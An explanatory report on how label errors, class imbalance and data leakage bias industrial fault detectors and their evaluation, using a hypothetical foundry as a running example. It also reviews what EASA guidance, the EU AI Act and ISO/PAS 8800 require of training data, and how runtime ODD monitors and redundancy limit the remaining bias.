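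Wrong labels also hide how rare a class is. In *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026), the researchers made the most common of ten image classes nominally 100 times as large as the rarest, then replaced 20% of the labels at random. The ratio according to the altered labels was 13 to 1, and with 40% replaced it was about 6 to 1. A correction based on recorded class sizes would therefore be too weak for the rarest classes. In the foundry, 1.74% of castings are recorded as cracked, but the true figure is 1%.

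Lowering the threshold can also make future labels less accurate. *Composite Score for Anomaly Detection in Imbalanced Real-World Industrial Dataset* (2022) explains that strict inspection limits cause many false alarms, and that operators who get used to overruling them also overrule some correct alarms. If the factory then trains on the operators' verdicts, the new data will contain more defective parts labelled as sound.

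### Cleaning removes rare cases

Software that looks for wrong labels by their high loss can mistake correct examples of a rare class for labelling errors, because those examples also have a high loss.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested labelling errors together with class imbalance on 7,008 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They changed about 20% of the labels, usually to a similar class, as measured by a trained network. They then used Co-teaching, which trains only on low-loss examples. It kept nearly all the correctly labelled examples of the most common class. But early in training it discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, because these had a higher loss than most of the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. Overall accuracy was 73%, compared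 with 80% for ordinary training.

A second experiment shows that imbalance can cause this failure. Ma and colleagues used photographs of nine kinds of tissue in roughly equal numbers, again with about 20% wrong labels, and Co-teaching beat ordinary training on every class. They then removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy (87.6% against 82.5%), but it now did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes, which overall accuracy alone would not show.

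Methods that correct a label by comparing it with similar examples can fail too. Jo and colleagues put label errors only in the two rare combinations of bird and background. As the error rate there rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of one such method fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. A large drop is expected at 60% because most labels in those groups are then wrong, so comparing similar examples tends to favour the wrong label.

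### An industrial experiment

In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the conflict between cleaning and rarity on factory products. They trained a single detector on all 15 products in MVTec AD, using one normal image for each of nine products and all the normal images for the other six. They then added defective images of the common products, without marking them as defective, until these made up 10% of the training set. They did the same with the 12 products in VisA, making seven of them rare. The table gives the AUROC (%), averaged over five runs.

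| Detector | MVTec AD, rare products | MVTec AD, common products | VisA, rare products | VisA, common products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 86.4 | 70.5 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| SoftPatch | 60.7 | 97.5 | 52.6 | 94.2 |
| TailedCore | 93.5 | 95.8 | 83.0 | 94.1 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 91.2 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 80.3 |

PatchCore stores patches that differ as much as possible from one another, so it keeps both the rare products and the defects. SoftPatch is a version of PatchCore that first discards the most unusual 15% of patches. This removes most defects, but also most patches from products with only one image.

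TailedCore treats the two cases separately. It estimates how many training images show the same product, using features averaged over the whole image. A small defect hardly changes these averages. It then filters all the images as SoftPatch does, but adds back the patches from rare products. In tests on both data sets, the estimate missed 0.1% of the rare-product images and wrongly let in about 5% of the defective ones. Those defects probably explain why TailedCore scored slightly below SoftPatch on the common products.

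The experiment is good evidence that a filter can mistake rare products for defects, but it overestimates how much defective training images harm PatchCore's performance. Those images were also in the test set, so PatchCore could compare a defect with a stored copy of the same defect. In the Valeo and Intel experiment, where such images were removed from the test set, PatchCore lost only 4.5 points when 16% of the training images were defective.

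TailedCore also assumes that every image of a rare product is normal. If the foundry's few bronze castings included a cracked one labelled "sound", the method would store the crack as normal.

AnomalyCLIP uses a general model of images and text and does not learn from the factory's own images, so neither fault in the data affected it. On MVTec AD it scored higher than PatchCore on both groups of products. A factory with very poor data could start with such a model, although AnomalyCLIP scored 14 points below TailedCore on VisA's common products.

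### Which repair should come first?

The experiments suggest correcting the labels of rare cases before rebalancing, without relying on an automatic filter to do it. At the foundry, testing the 174 castings labelled "cracked" with X-rays would correct 99 of the 124 wrong labels. Testing all 200 bronze castings as well would find any missed bronze cracks. Together, these checks would take fewer than 400 tests, or 4% of the castings, and leave about 25 wrong labels, nearly all of them missed cracks in aluminium.

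*CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest support for correcting labels first. It compared 29 methods for imbalanced data on 73 tabular datasets. On the 15 datasets where the largest class was 10 to 50 times the size of the smallest, a decision tree had an average precision of 34.9 without treatment. Duplicating rare examples lowered this to 34.1 and randomly discarding common ones lowered it to 23.6, while a cleaning method raised it to 36.2. The gain is small, and the cleaning methods removed only examples of common classes near the boundary with rare ones, so they could not make Co-teaching's mistake of discarding a rare class.

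Liu and colleagues also relabelled 10% of the rare examples as common and the same number of common ones as rare. In the foundry, that would be only 20 wrong labels in 10,000. The relabelling hurt the decision tree about as much as removing 80% of the rare examples, which increased the imbalance fivefold.

Faulty measurements also matter, some more than others. In *Classifying Imbalanced Data* (2024), Widmann altered between 5% and 25% of the values in ten imbalanced data sets, one of them on predictive maintenance. A few large errors made classification considerably worse. When Widmann instead altered chosen measurements, errors in the least important three quarters had little effect. A factory can therefore start by checking the few sensors its model relies on most.

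After correcting the labels, engineers can collect more examples for the combinations with the fewest, then rebalance using the corrected class sizes and set the threshold last. Jo and colleagues' own method uses a small trusted set of correctly labelled validation images, and gives more weight to training images that resemble those from the rare groups. With 30% of the labels reversed, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 85.3%. But the validation set has to include every group that matters, so the foundry would still need some verified examples of bronze cracks.

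The evidence for cleaning before rebalancing is indirect, because none of these experiments compared it with the reverse order. Liu and colleagues varied label errors and imbalance one at a time and left their combined effect to future work. Jung and colleagues made whole products rare, whereas the foundry's problem is a rare fault. Most of the label errors in these experiments were artificial, and people's mistakes are harder to find.

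The least understood combination is label errors with changed conditions. Qiao and Low used four data sets to train models on photographs from several settings and test them on a setting missing from training. Raising the share of wrong labels from 10% to 25% lowered the accuracy of models trained with Group DRO by 1 to 8 percentage points. They did not run the same test without a change of setting, so the result can't show whether new conditions make label errors more harmful. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) calls the combination an open research challenge. None of these experiments varied all three sources at once. The bronze calculation shows how few correct examples can remain, but not how many bronze cracks a detector trained on them would miss.

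## Why can a biased model pass its tests?

Engineers usually divide one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so both sets have the same flaws. If all the photographs were taken in January, the test can't show how the model copes with summer light. If inspectors overlooked short cracks, the labels in both sets omit them, and a model that misses them scores well. When faults are rare, a detector of little use can still score well on common measures of performance, and a test with only a few faulty parts can't rule out a high miss rate.

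### Conditions missing from both sets

A test estimates the average error in the conditions that the test set covers. Suppose the foundry's detector is wrong on 1% of castings in winter light and on 30% in summer glare, and glare affects a quarter of the year's production. Its error rate over the year is

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 30% = 8.25%.

If the foundry took all its photographs in January and set aside a random fifth for testing, the test result would be about 1%. With more January photographs, the engineers would only measure this figure more precisely.

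A random split can also put closely related examples in both the training and test sets, so that a model does well on the test by remembering its training data. This problem, called leakage, is common with vibration and other sensor data because engineers cut each recording into short windows. If a window has 50 readings and the next one starts one reading later, the two share 49. A random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

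Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, studied this with data from simulated jet engines, bearings and a hydraulic rig. Careless splits could raise a model's measured accuracy to 99.9% when its true accuracy was between about 20% and 60%. To prevent this, they divided each recording into separate stretches, assigned each stretch to one set, and only then cut the windows. This removes the shared readings, but their bearing data comes from a single run to failure, so the same bearings still appear in both sets.

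### The Case Western Reserve bearings

Using the same bearings in the training and test sets can inflate a model's score even when no readings overlap. The best-documented example is the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) collection of artificially damaged bearings. Its makers gave each faulty bearing one small pit, in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, and recorded its vibration at several motor loads. Researchers often trained a model on some loads and tested it on another to see how it handled changed conditions, but this put the same bearings in both sets.

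Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, pointed out that the training and test recordings then come from the same bearings. Each bearing has its own slight irregularities and, in this data, only one fault, so a model can identify the fault by recognising the bearing.

Hendriks and colleagues split the data by fault size instead, so that the damaged bearings in the test set were not in the training set. Accuracy fell from 95% to 53%, according to Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*. They also describe a study by Abburi and colleagues in which a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5% when the researchers used different damaged bearings for training and testing. Some leakage remained in both studies because the CWRU data has only one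 pair of healthy bearings, so recordings of them were in both the training and test sets.

A stricter split also leaves fewer bearings for training, so part of the fall could come from a worse model. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled this out by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the test set. For the CWRU data, they trained each network on recordings of three damaged bearings. They ran similar experiments on the Paderborn bearings and a University of Ottawa collection. The table shows the AUROC (%) averaged over fault types, with ranges covering three ways of presenting the signal to the network.

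| Data | Later part of the training recordings | Same bearings, other conditions | Other bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 100 | 100 | 63–64 |
| Paderborn | 99–100 | 87–92 | 54–77 |
| Ottawa | 100 | 90–94 | 87–90 |

This is strong evidence that leakage inflates scores, though the size of the effect varies. The CWRU gap is probably extreme, because a network has little chance to learn what damaged bearings have in common from only three of them, and the other bearings had faults of a different size. The gap in the Ottawa experiment is small partly because only some of the test recordings in the middle column came from bearings used in training.

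Leakage can also lead engineers to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues simulated bearings for which the best possible accuracy was 90.3%. A simple linear classifier exceeded that limit on bearings from its training set, which was possible only because it recognised them. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than the linear classifier when it had four or more bearings to learn from. In their main tests on new CWRU bearings, a combination of decision trees reached an AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 74.5% for a neural network.

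An earlier review found that 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU data were open to this kind of bias. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one didn't explain its splitting method. All but one of the 18 reported scores above 97%, which is weak evidence that their models would work on a newly installed bearing.

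### Choosing the best result on the test set

A model passes through its training data many times, and its test score goes up and down between these passes, called epochs. Some researchers measure the test score after every epoch and report the best one, which is partly luck. If random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten independent measurements is on average about 3 points too high. Successive epochs are not independent, which reduces the effect, but a long training run has far more than ten epochs.

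Baitieva and colleagues call the practice widespread in research on anomaly detectors, citing the papers that introduced SimpleNet and MSFlow, among others. The choice of epoch can greatly affect the score. On VAD, a set of real production photographs, SimpleNet's AUROC was 68.4% after 160 epochs. When the researchers used a separate validation set to decide when to stop, training ended after about 12 epochs and the AUROC was 82.5%.

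Choosing the epoch on a validation set is legitimate, but it usually requires defective examples. Most anomaly-detection data sets have these only in the test set, which is probably why researchers use the test set to choose the epoch. The same bias arises when engineers try several models or thresholds on the test set and report the best result.

### When nearly every part is sound

A model that classifies every casting as sound is right 99% of the time at the foundry but misses every crack. Laboratory data often has the opposite imbalance. Many bearing datasets contain far more recordings of faulty bearings than of healthy ones, so a model can have high accuracy while classifying every healthy bearing as damaged, as Vieira and colleagues note.

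AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common faults are. For the same reason, it can't show how many alarms will be false. Suppose a detector's scores for sound castings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for cracked castings follow the same curve shifted up by 3. The AUROC is then about 98%. At a threshold that catches 90 of the 100 cracked castings, about 4.3% of the 9,900 sound castings (425) also trigger an alarm, so only 17% of alarms are correct.

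*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same effect with artificial data in which one class is 100 times as common as the other. The ROC curve looks excellent, but precision is too low for many practical uses.

Results on real bearings can be worse. When Vieira and colleagues tested a network on new Paderborn bearings, its AUROC for inner-ring damage was about 90%. To catch 90% of these faults, the network also raised false alarms on 24% of the other recordings. If one bearing in 100 had such damage, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be correct.

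The AUROC also summarises performance across every possible threshold, whereas a factory uses one. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also use an industrial measure, the share of sound parts that a system can clear while missing 2% of defective ones.

This measure depends heavily on the hardest defects. Suppose 95 of the foundry's 100 cracks are obvious, and the other five leave no visible trace, so those castings score like sound ones. The AUROC is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50% = 97.5%. But to catch 98 cracks, the foundry has to flag three of the five invisible ones, and the threshold that does so also flags about 60% of the sound castings, so only about 40% pass without inspection.

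A detector with a higher AUROC can pass fewer sound parts at the same miss rate. On VAD, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0% and MSFlow 84.4%. But when both missed 2% of defective parts, PatchCore passed only 16.5% of the sound parts and MSFlow 26.6%.

### How many faulty parts a test needs

A detector that misses a share m of cracked castings has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n cracked castings in a test. If a test includes 20 cracked castings, a detector that misses about 14% of them on average still has a 5% chance of catching them all. Engineers who see no misses among 20 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 14%, or one cracked casting in seven.

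The limit is approximately 3/n. The foundry's test of 10,000 castings includes 100 cracked ones, so finding all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1%, the foundry would need to test 299 cracked castings (about 30,000 castings in all) with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

The examples also have to be independent. If the foundry takes 15 photographs of each of 20 cracked castings, the test is closer to having 20 examples than 300. In the Ottawa experiments, a test set of up to 240 one-second segments came from only 24 recordings of eight bearings. Vieira and colleagues note that many of the segments were so alike that they received nearly the same score.

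Small numbers of defects also affect the industrial measure. In a test with fewer than 50 defective parts, a single miss puts the miss rate above the 2% limit, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch every defect. The result then depends entirely on the defect that is hardest to detect.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose the foundry's inspectors labelled the test set with the same error rates as before, missing 25 of 100 cracked castings and wrongly flagging 99 sound ones. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 cracked castings, but only 75 of them would be among the 174 labelled "cracked". Its measured recall would therefore be 75/174, or 43%, and its precision 75/100, or 75%. Its AUROC would be about 71% if the inspectors' mistakes were unrelated to its scores.

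Suppose a second model catches only the 75 cracks that the inspectors found. Its measured recall is also 43%, but its precision is 100%. Engineers who trust the labels would prefer this model, although it misses a quarter of the cracks. Such a model is realistic because cracks that are hard for inspectors to see are often hard for models to detect too.

Mistakes in handling data can have the same effect. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) describes an old error in its CWRU files. The recordings labelled "ball" and "inner" both came from bearings with inner-ring damage but differed in sampling rate, and the real recordings of ball faults had gone unused. A model could separate the two classes by sampling rate alone, and a test on the same files would count those answers as correct diagnoses.

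Standard test sets contain errors too. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. Errors at this rate matter when engineers choose between models whose scores differ by a point or two.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, from September 2026, found that missing labels are the main problem when every object in a test set has to be marked. For the study, people marked the objects in four standard collections again, with at least 11 answers on the class of each object. The last column shows objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class probability of at least 80% based on those answers, as a share of the original labels.

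| Collection | Original objects | Objects after relabelling | Increase | Clear, larger objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 9% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5% | 3.6% |

Most of the added objects are small, partly hidden or crowded together, and some lie in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately left out. The last column is therefore a fairer measure of mistakes. The new labels are also incomplete. Experts who checked samples found that 4% to 12% of visible objects were still unlabelled.

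The test counts a false alarm if a detector finds an unlabelled pedestrian, but no error if the detector misses one. In the study, scores changed with the labels, but the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. Faulty labels may therefore do less harm when engineers compare detectors than when they have to show that one meets a fixed requirement, such as 95% recall.

Arp and colleagues advise against deleting doubtful examples from a test set, because doing so makes the set unrepresentative. The remaining examples are also likely to be easier than those the model will process in use.

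### Tests that can reveal the faults

A test can reveal a mismatch if engineers withhold whole groups of data from training. Vieira and colleagues argue that the split between training and test data should match the intended use. If maintenance crews will replace bearings, the test bearings should be new to the model. Many plants don't record which bearing is installed where, but engineers can withhold all data from certain sensors instead. Withholding a whole machine is safer, because neighbouring sensors can pick up the same vibrations. The foundry could withhold a camera, a mould or an entire plant, much as Bougacha and colleagues tested runway detectors on airports absent from training.

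Engineers can also train on older data and test on newer data, which shows how well a model performs as conditions gradually change. Arp and colleagues cite research on malware detectors whose results were inflated because the researchers had mixed past and future samples. A split by time reveals only changes that have already happened. No split reveals a flaw common to all the groups, such as electrical interference that appears in every recording of a faulty bearing but in none of the healthy recordings.

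Separate results for each condition are more informative than an average. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026) tested neural networks on six kinds of change. The table gives the average F1 score over the classes.

| Change between training and test | Data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Motor load | CWRU | 1.00 |
| Larger faults, on different bearings | CWRU | 0.51 |
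| Sampling rate | CWRU | 0.36 |
| Rotation speed | Paderborn | 0.54 |
| Natural instead of artificial damage | Paderborn | 0.64 |
| Different bearings | Paderborn | 0.33 |

The six scores average 0.56, but one is perfect and another is not far above guessing. The perfect score comes from a test on the same bearings as the training data, although the paper's title includes the word "leakage-safe". Knap and colleagues also report the best of four networks for each change, so the other scores are probably a little high.

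Results can vary even within one kind of change. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* withheld one rotation speed at a time from another bearing collection. The scores were about 25% and 27% when the withheld speeds were 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, lower than in the most favourable case.

Engineers can also add difficult conditions to the test set on purpose. Sahu and Carlan propose keeping new test data if adding it lowers the model's score. This is a good way to find defects, but the overall score then no longer estimates the error rate in use unless engineers weight each condition by how common it is.

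To find errors in its test labels, the foundry needs an independent check, such as X-rays. It should X-ray every casting in the test set, because the common shortcut of rechecking only those where the model's prediction differs from the label misses every crack missing from both. If it can afford 2,000 X-rays, it will find about 20 cracked castings, and even if the model detects them all, its true miss rate could still be 14%. Cracked castings that customers return are a cheaper source of examples, but they probably include too many large cracks, because customers are less likely to notice small ones.

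## What do safety rules require when the data cannot be perfect?

Rules for machine learning in safety-related products mostly govern how developers handle data and set few limits on its quality. The EU's AI Act requires data sets to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In aviation, EASA expects each applicant to write its own data requirements and show that the data meets them. Neither the Act nor EASA sets a maximum share of wrong labels or a minimum number of rare cases. Some bias will therefore remain, and engineers have to limit its effects in other ways, such as with monitors that check whether a system is operating within the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain). These protections work much better against unfamiliar conditions than against wrong labels.

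### Aviation guidance

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, isn't binding. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues noted that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

The concept paper asks applicants to define the ODD and, in parallel, to write requirements for the data. These include requirements for the accuracy and resolution of each measurement, the quality of the labels, and the origin, completeness and representativeness of the data. An applicant that buys labels from another company must also set requirements for that supplier.

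EASA lists several ways errors can enter the data, including using different cameras in development and operation, relying on a single source, and mislabelling. It also warns that people or tools can introduce errors when they clean the data or remove supposed outliers. This matters for rare faults because they can look like outliers.

Applicants then have to verify the data, test the model and confirm that the testing was complete. They should examine how much the trained model changes when some training examples change or have wrong labels, and test it on inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD). The test data should ideally be real, with simulated data for cases such as flight beyond an aircraft's normal limits. The main LARD 2.0 experiments used only simulated test images, so they wouldn't meet this ideal.

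Some requirements depend on how critical the application is. In low-criticality applications, EASA might allow the training and test sets to share some data. This seems risky, since shared data can raise a test score far above a model's real performance. The agency does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation, so if conditions drift, engineers have to retrain the model and verify it again.

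### Aviation rules in preparation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for a three-month consultation. It contains detailed but general specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply them to the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on pilots, air traffic control, aerodromes and drones among those the work could affect. The agency's overview for a conference in September 2026 included the first proposal but not the second.

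In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds other AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers operations in which the human user may be absent. When the user is absent, human review would offer little protection against errors from biased data.

Industry groups are writing a standard for the same purpose, ED-324/ARP6983, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026.

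### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act, which is binding law, covers data for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative of it. They must also suit the place and setting in which the system will operate, and be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The page's summary omits this qualification, but the summary has no legal force.

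Developers also have to look for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This would apply to a factory that retrains its detector on the verdicts of operators who are used to overruling alarms. Developers also have to identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

Article 10 allows data sets to meet the quality criteria individually or in combination. Developers could therefore argue that a training set with added rare cases is acceptable alongside a representative test set. This reading would fit the technical evidence better than requiring realistic proportions in every set.

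The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain listed areas of use, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

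Article 10 does not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles, which have their own safety laws. In aviation, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to this indirect system, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

The foundry's crack detector probably isn't a high-risk system. The European Union's amendment clarifies that AI for quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. Finding cracks in brake parts does relate to safety, but the detector is factory equipment, not a component of the car. A serious fault in its training data could therefore let cracked brake parts onto the road without any breach of Article 10.

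### Road vehicles

The main document on AI safety in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a voluntary specification that ISO published in 2024. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken chip, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate. A pedestrian detector trained on too few foggy scenes falls mostly under ISO 21448, because nothing in it has broken.

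Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, build, verify and maintain a data set much as they would a component, and they analyse how the data's shortcomings could lead to unsafe behaviour.

### Do the rules demand measured levels?

The table compares how the aviation guidance and the AI Act treat the three sources of bias.

| | EASA's concept paper | Article 10 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with conditions of use | Applicants check completeness and representativeness against the ODD | Data must be "sufficiently representative" and suit the setting |
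| Class imbalance | Appears only in passing, in a suggested method for checking data sets | Not named, though data must have "appropriate statistical properties" |
| Wrong measurements and labels | Applicants set the required accuracy and verify it | As few errors as possible |

The aviation guidance therefore leads to measured limits, which the applicant chooses. This is reasonable because a single limit would be hard to write. In the foundry's data, only 1.24% of all labels were wrong, but 57% of the "cracked" labels were. A rule that allowed 2% wrong labels would accept this data, so a useful limit would have to apply to each class separately. But when applicants choose the limits, the result depends on how closely the regulator examines them.

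EASA does ask for one kind of number, a generalisation bound. This is a limit on the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. One such bound is

gap < √([d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n),

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit will fail. Suppose the foundry chooses a type of model with a d of 1,000, which is low for a neural network, and sets δ to 5%. With 10,000 photographs, the limit is 55 percentage points, which is useless. To lower it to one point, the foundry would need about 124 million photographs.

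The agency acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks, and suggests calculating one from a large test set instead. If the test data played no part in building the model, a standard formula is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), which gives about 1.2 percentage points for n = 10,000 test photographs and δ = 0.05.

That limit does not account for any of the three sources of bias. It holds only if the test photographs are a random sample from the conditions of use and have correct labels. It also covers only the overall error, which is 1% for a model that misses every crack. The foundry would need a separate limit for cracked castings, and with 100 examples of these, the same formula gives 12 percentage points.

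### Protections against the remaining bias

Engineers can add protections around a model whose data has faults.

| Protection | Catches mismatch | Catches rare faults the model never learned | Catches effects of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Yes, for known gaps | Only faults confined to an excluded condition | Only errors confined to an excluded condition |
| Monitor of the ODD | Yes, if the ODD lists the condition | No | No |
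| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Often | Sometimes, if the fault looks unusual | No |
| Second model trained on the same data | Sometimes | Rarely | Not if the errors are consistent |
| Independent method, such as X-rays | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Human review | Often | Often | Not if reviewers repeat the labellers' mistakes |

Narrowing the ODD is the simplest of these. EASA lets applicants give the learned component a smaller range of conditions than the whole system, for example by excluding some kinds of weather. Another part of the system then has to handle the excluded conditions.

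The foundry could exclude bronze, which makes up 2% of its castings, and X-ray all 200 bronze castings in a run of 10,000. This would avoid both the shortage of cracked bronze examples and the doubtful labels on them. The foundry knows each casting's alloy in advance, so it can do this for bronze but not for castings with short cracks, because it would first have to find the cracks.

### Flight tests of a domain monitor

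A restricted operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the system can detect when it has left that domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) discusses objectives in which EASA asks applicants to design systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution. The team, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested such a monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The taxi's camera has to detect people on the landing site so that the taxi can abort the landing.

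The researchers defined an operational design domain (ODD) with altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of no more than 10 degrees. They also set virtual boundaries around the test area. The monitor checked these conditions using position and motion sensors, so a camera fault wouldn't affect it. A safety switch accepted the detector's results only when the monitor found no violation and the image resembled the training data. Otherwise, a warning would appear and the pilot would have to judge the camera image without relying on the detector.

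In October 2022 the team made twelve flights over an airfield, using mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. They deliberately flew six of the flights outside the ODD, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand, which contained 684 mannequins, and compared the detector's results with and without the images from outside the ODD.

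| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Only those inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

This is good evidence that the ODD described where the detector works. The detector's output was the same in both rows, so the monitor didn't find more people. It only identified the images on which the detector was unreliable, and the pilot would still have to spot any person in them. The gain also depends on the choice of flights, and would probably have been much smaller if only one flight in twelve had left the ODD.

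Inside the ODD, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the domain monitor can't warn of such misses. Torens and colleagues explain that missing a person is more dangerous than a false alarm, which usually only delays a landing or diverts the aircraft. They add that a hovering aircraft could assess the same scene several times. If the misses were independent, three images would reduce the miss rate to about 0.2%. But clothes that blend into the ground in one image will probably blend in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

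The tests took place at one airfield with a plain background, and the monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot. They therefore show that the filter selects better images but not that landings become safer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ODD can't list everything that affects an image. The DLR team therefore also measured four properties of each picture: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail in its grey tones (entropy) and the share of pixels on edges. For the last flight, they put three layers of transparent tape on the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge share stayed at or below 0.01 in the blurred images and at or above 0.1 in the others, so a threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

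The result is encouraging, but it concerns one severe, artificial fault, and only one of the four measures identified the blurred images as unfamiliar.

Properties can also be ordinary separately and unusual together. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how properties vary together. With two properties x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and a correlation r between them, it is

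distance = √([x² − 2rxy + y²] / [1 − r²]).

Suppose brightness and edge share have a correlation of 0.9 in the foundry's photographs, because better light reveals more texture. A photograph two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2. One that is equally bright but has an edge share two standard deviations below average has a distance of about 9. Separate limits on brightness and edge share would treat the two photographs alike, but the second probably has a fault such as glare.

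Engineers have to choose a distance above which the system rejects an image. A lower limit catches more unfamiliar images but makes the detector unavailable more often. If the foundry's monitor rejected 5% of photographs, inspectors would have to examine 500 castings in every run of 10,000. In an aircraft, frequent switching between the model and its backup can cause problems of its own.

Such limits cannot detect errors that the model has learned from wrong labels. If the foundry's inspectors overlooked every short crack, the model has learned to pass castings with such cracks. When another such casting arrives, the alloy, lighting and camera position are all within the ODD, and the photograph closely resembles the training data. A confidence monitor, which Torens and colleagues list among EASA's objectives, would not flag the casting either.

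### Redundancy by other means

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating it, but the copies have to fail in different ways. Suppose the foundry uses two models that each miss 10% of cracks. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. But if both learned from the same photographs, in which inspectors had labelled all short cracks as "sound", both would miss the short cracks. If these make up 8% of all cracks, each model also misses about 2.2% of the other cracks, and the share that both miss is

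0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8.04%.

The second model catches about a fifth of the cracks that the first one misses, instead of nine tenths. A different network design or random start wouldn't help much, because the error comes from the labels. A second camera wouldn't help either if the same inspectors labelled its photographs. An X-ray or eddy-current test could help because it measures the crack in another way.

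The backup can also be a conventional program. In runtime assurance, a monitor switches from the learned component to a simpler recovery function when results become unsafe. Werner and colleagues describe a similar combination for collision avoidance, called Safety Net, in which neural networks compress a large table of precalculated advice to save memory. The hybrid design can ensure that the compressed advice remains correct because the table supplies the right answers for comparison. The foundry has no such table for cracks. Its recovery function would be a slower inspection, and the monitor would need some sign of trouble before switching to it.

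### Human review

A person can notice things that nobody listed in the ODD, such as grey stains from a new release agent. But people can trust a model too much or too little. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, clear alerts and a realistic chance to intervene. The pilot in the DLR design can see the camera image, but may have little time to search it for people during a landing.

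A reviewer can correct errors only in the items they examine. An inspector who rechecks only the 150 castings that the foundry's detector flagged can remove the 70 false alarms but never sees the 20 cracks the detector missed. To find those, the inspector would have to examine all 9,850 castings that passed. If the inspector missed 30% of the cracks, the same share that airline inspectors missed on the tie-clips, the search would find about 14 of the 20. The actual number would probably be lower, because people and models tend to miss the same cracks.

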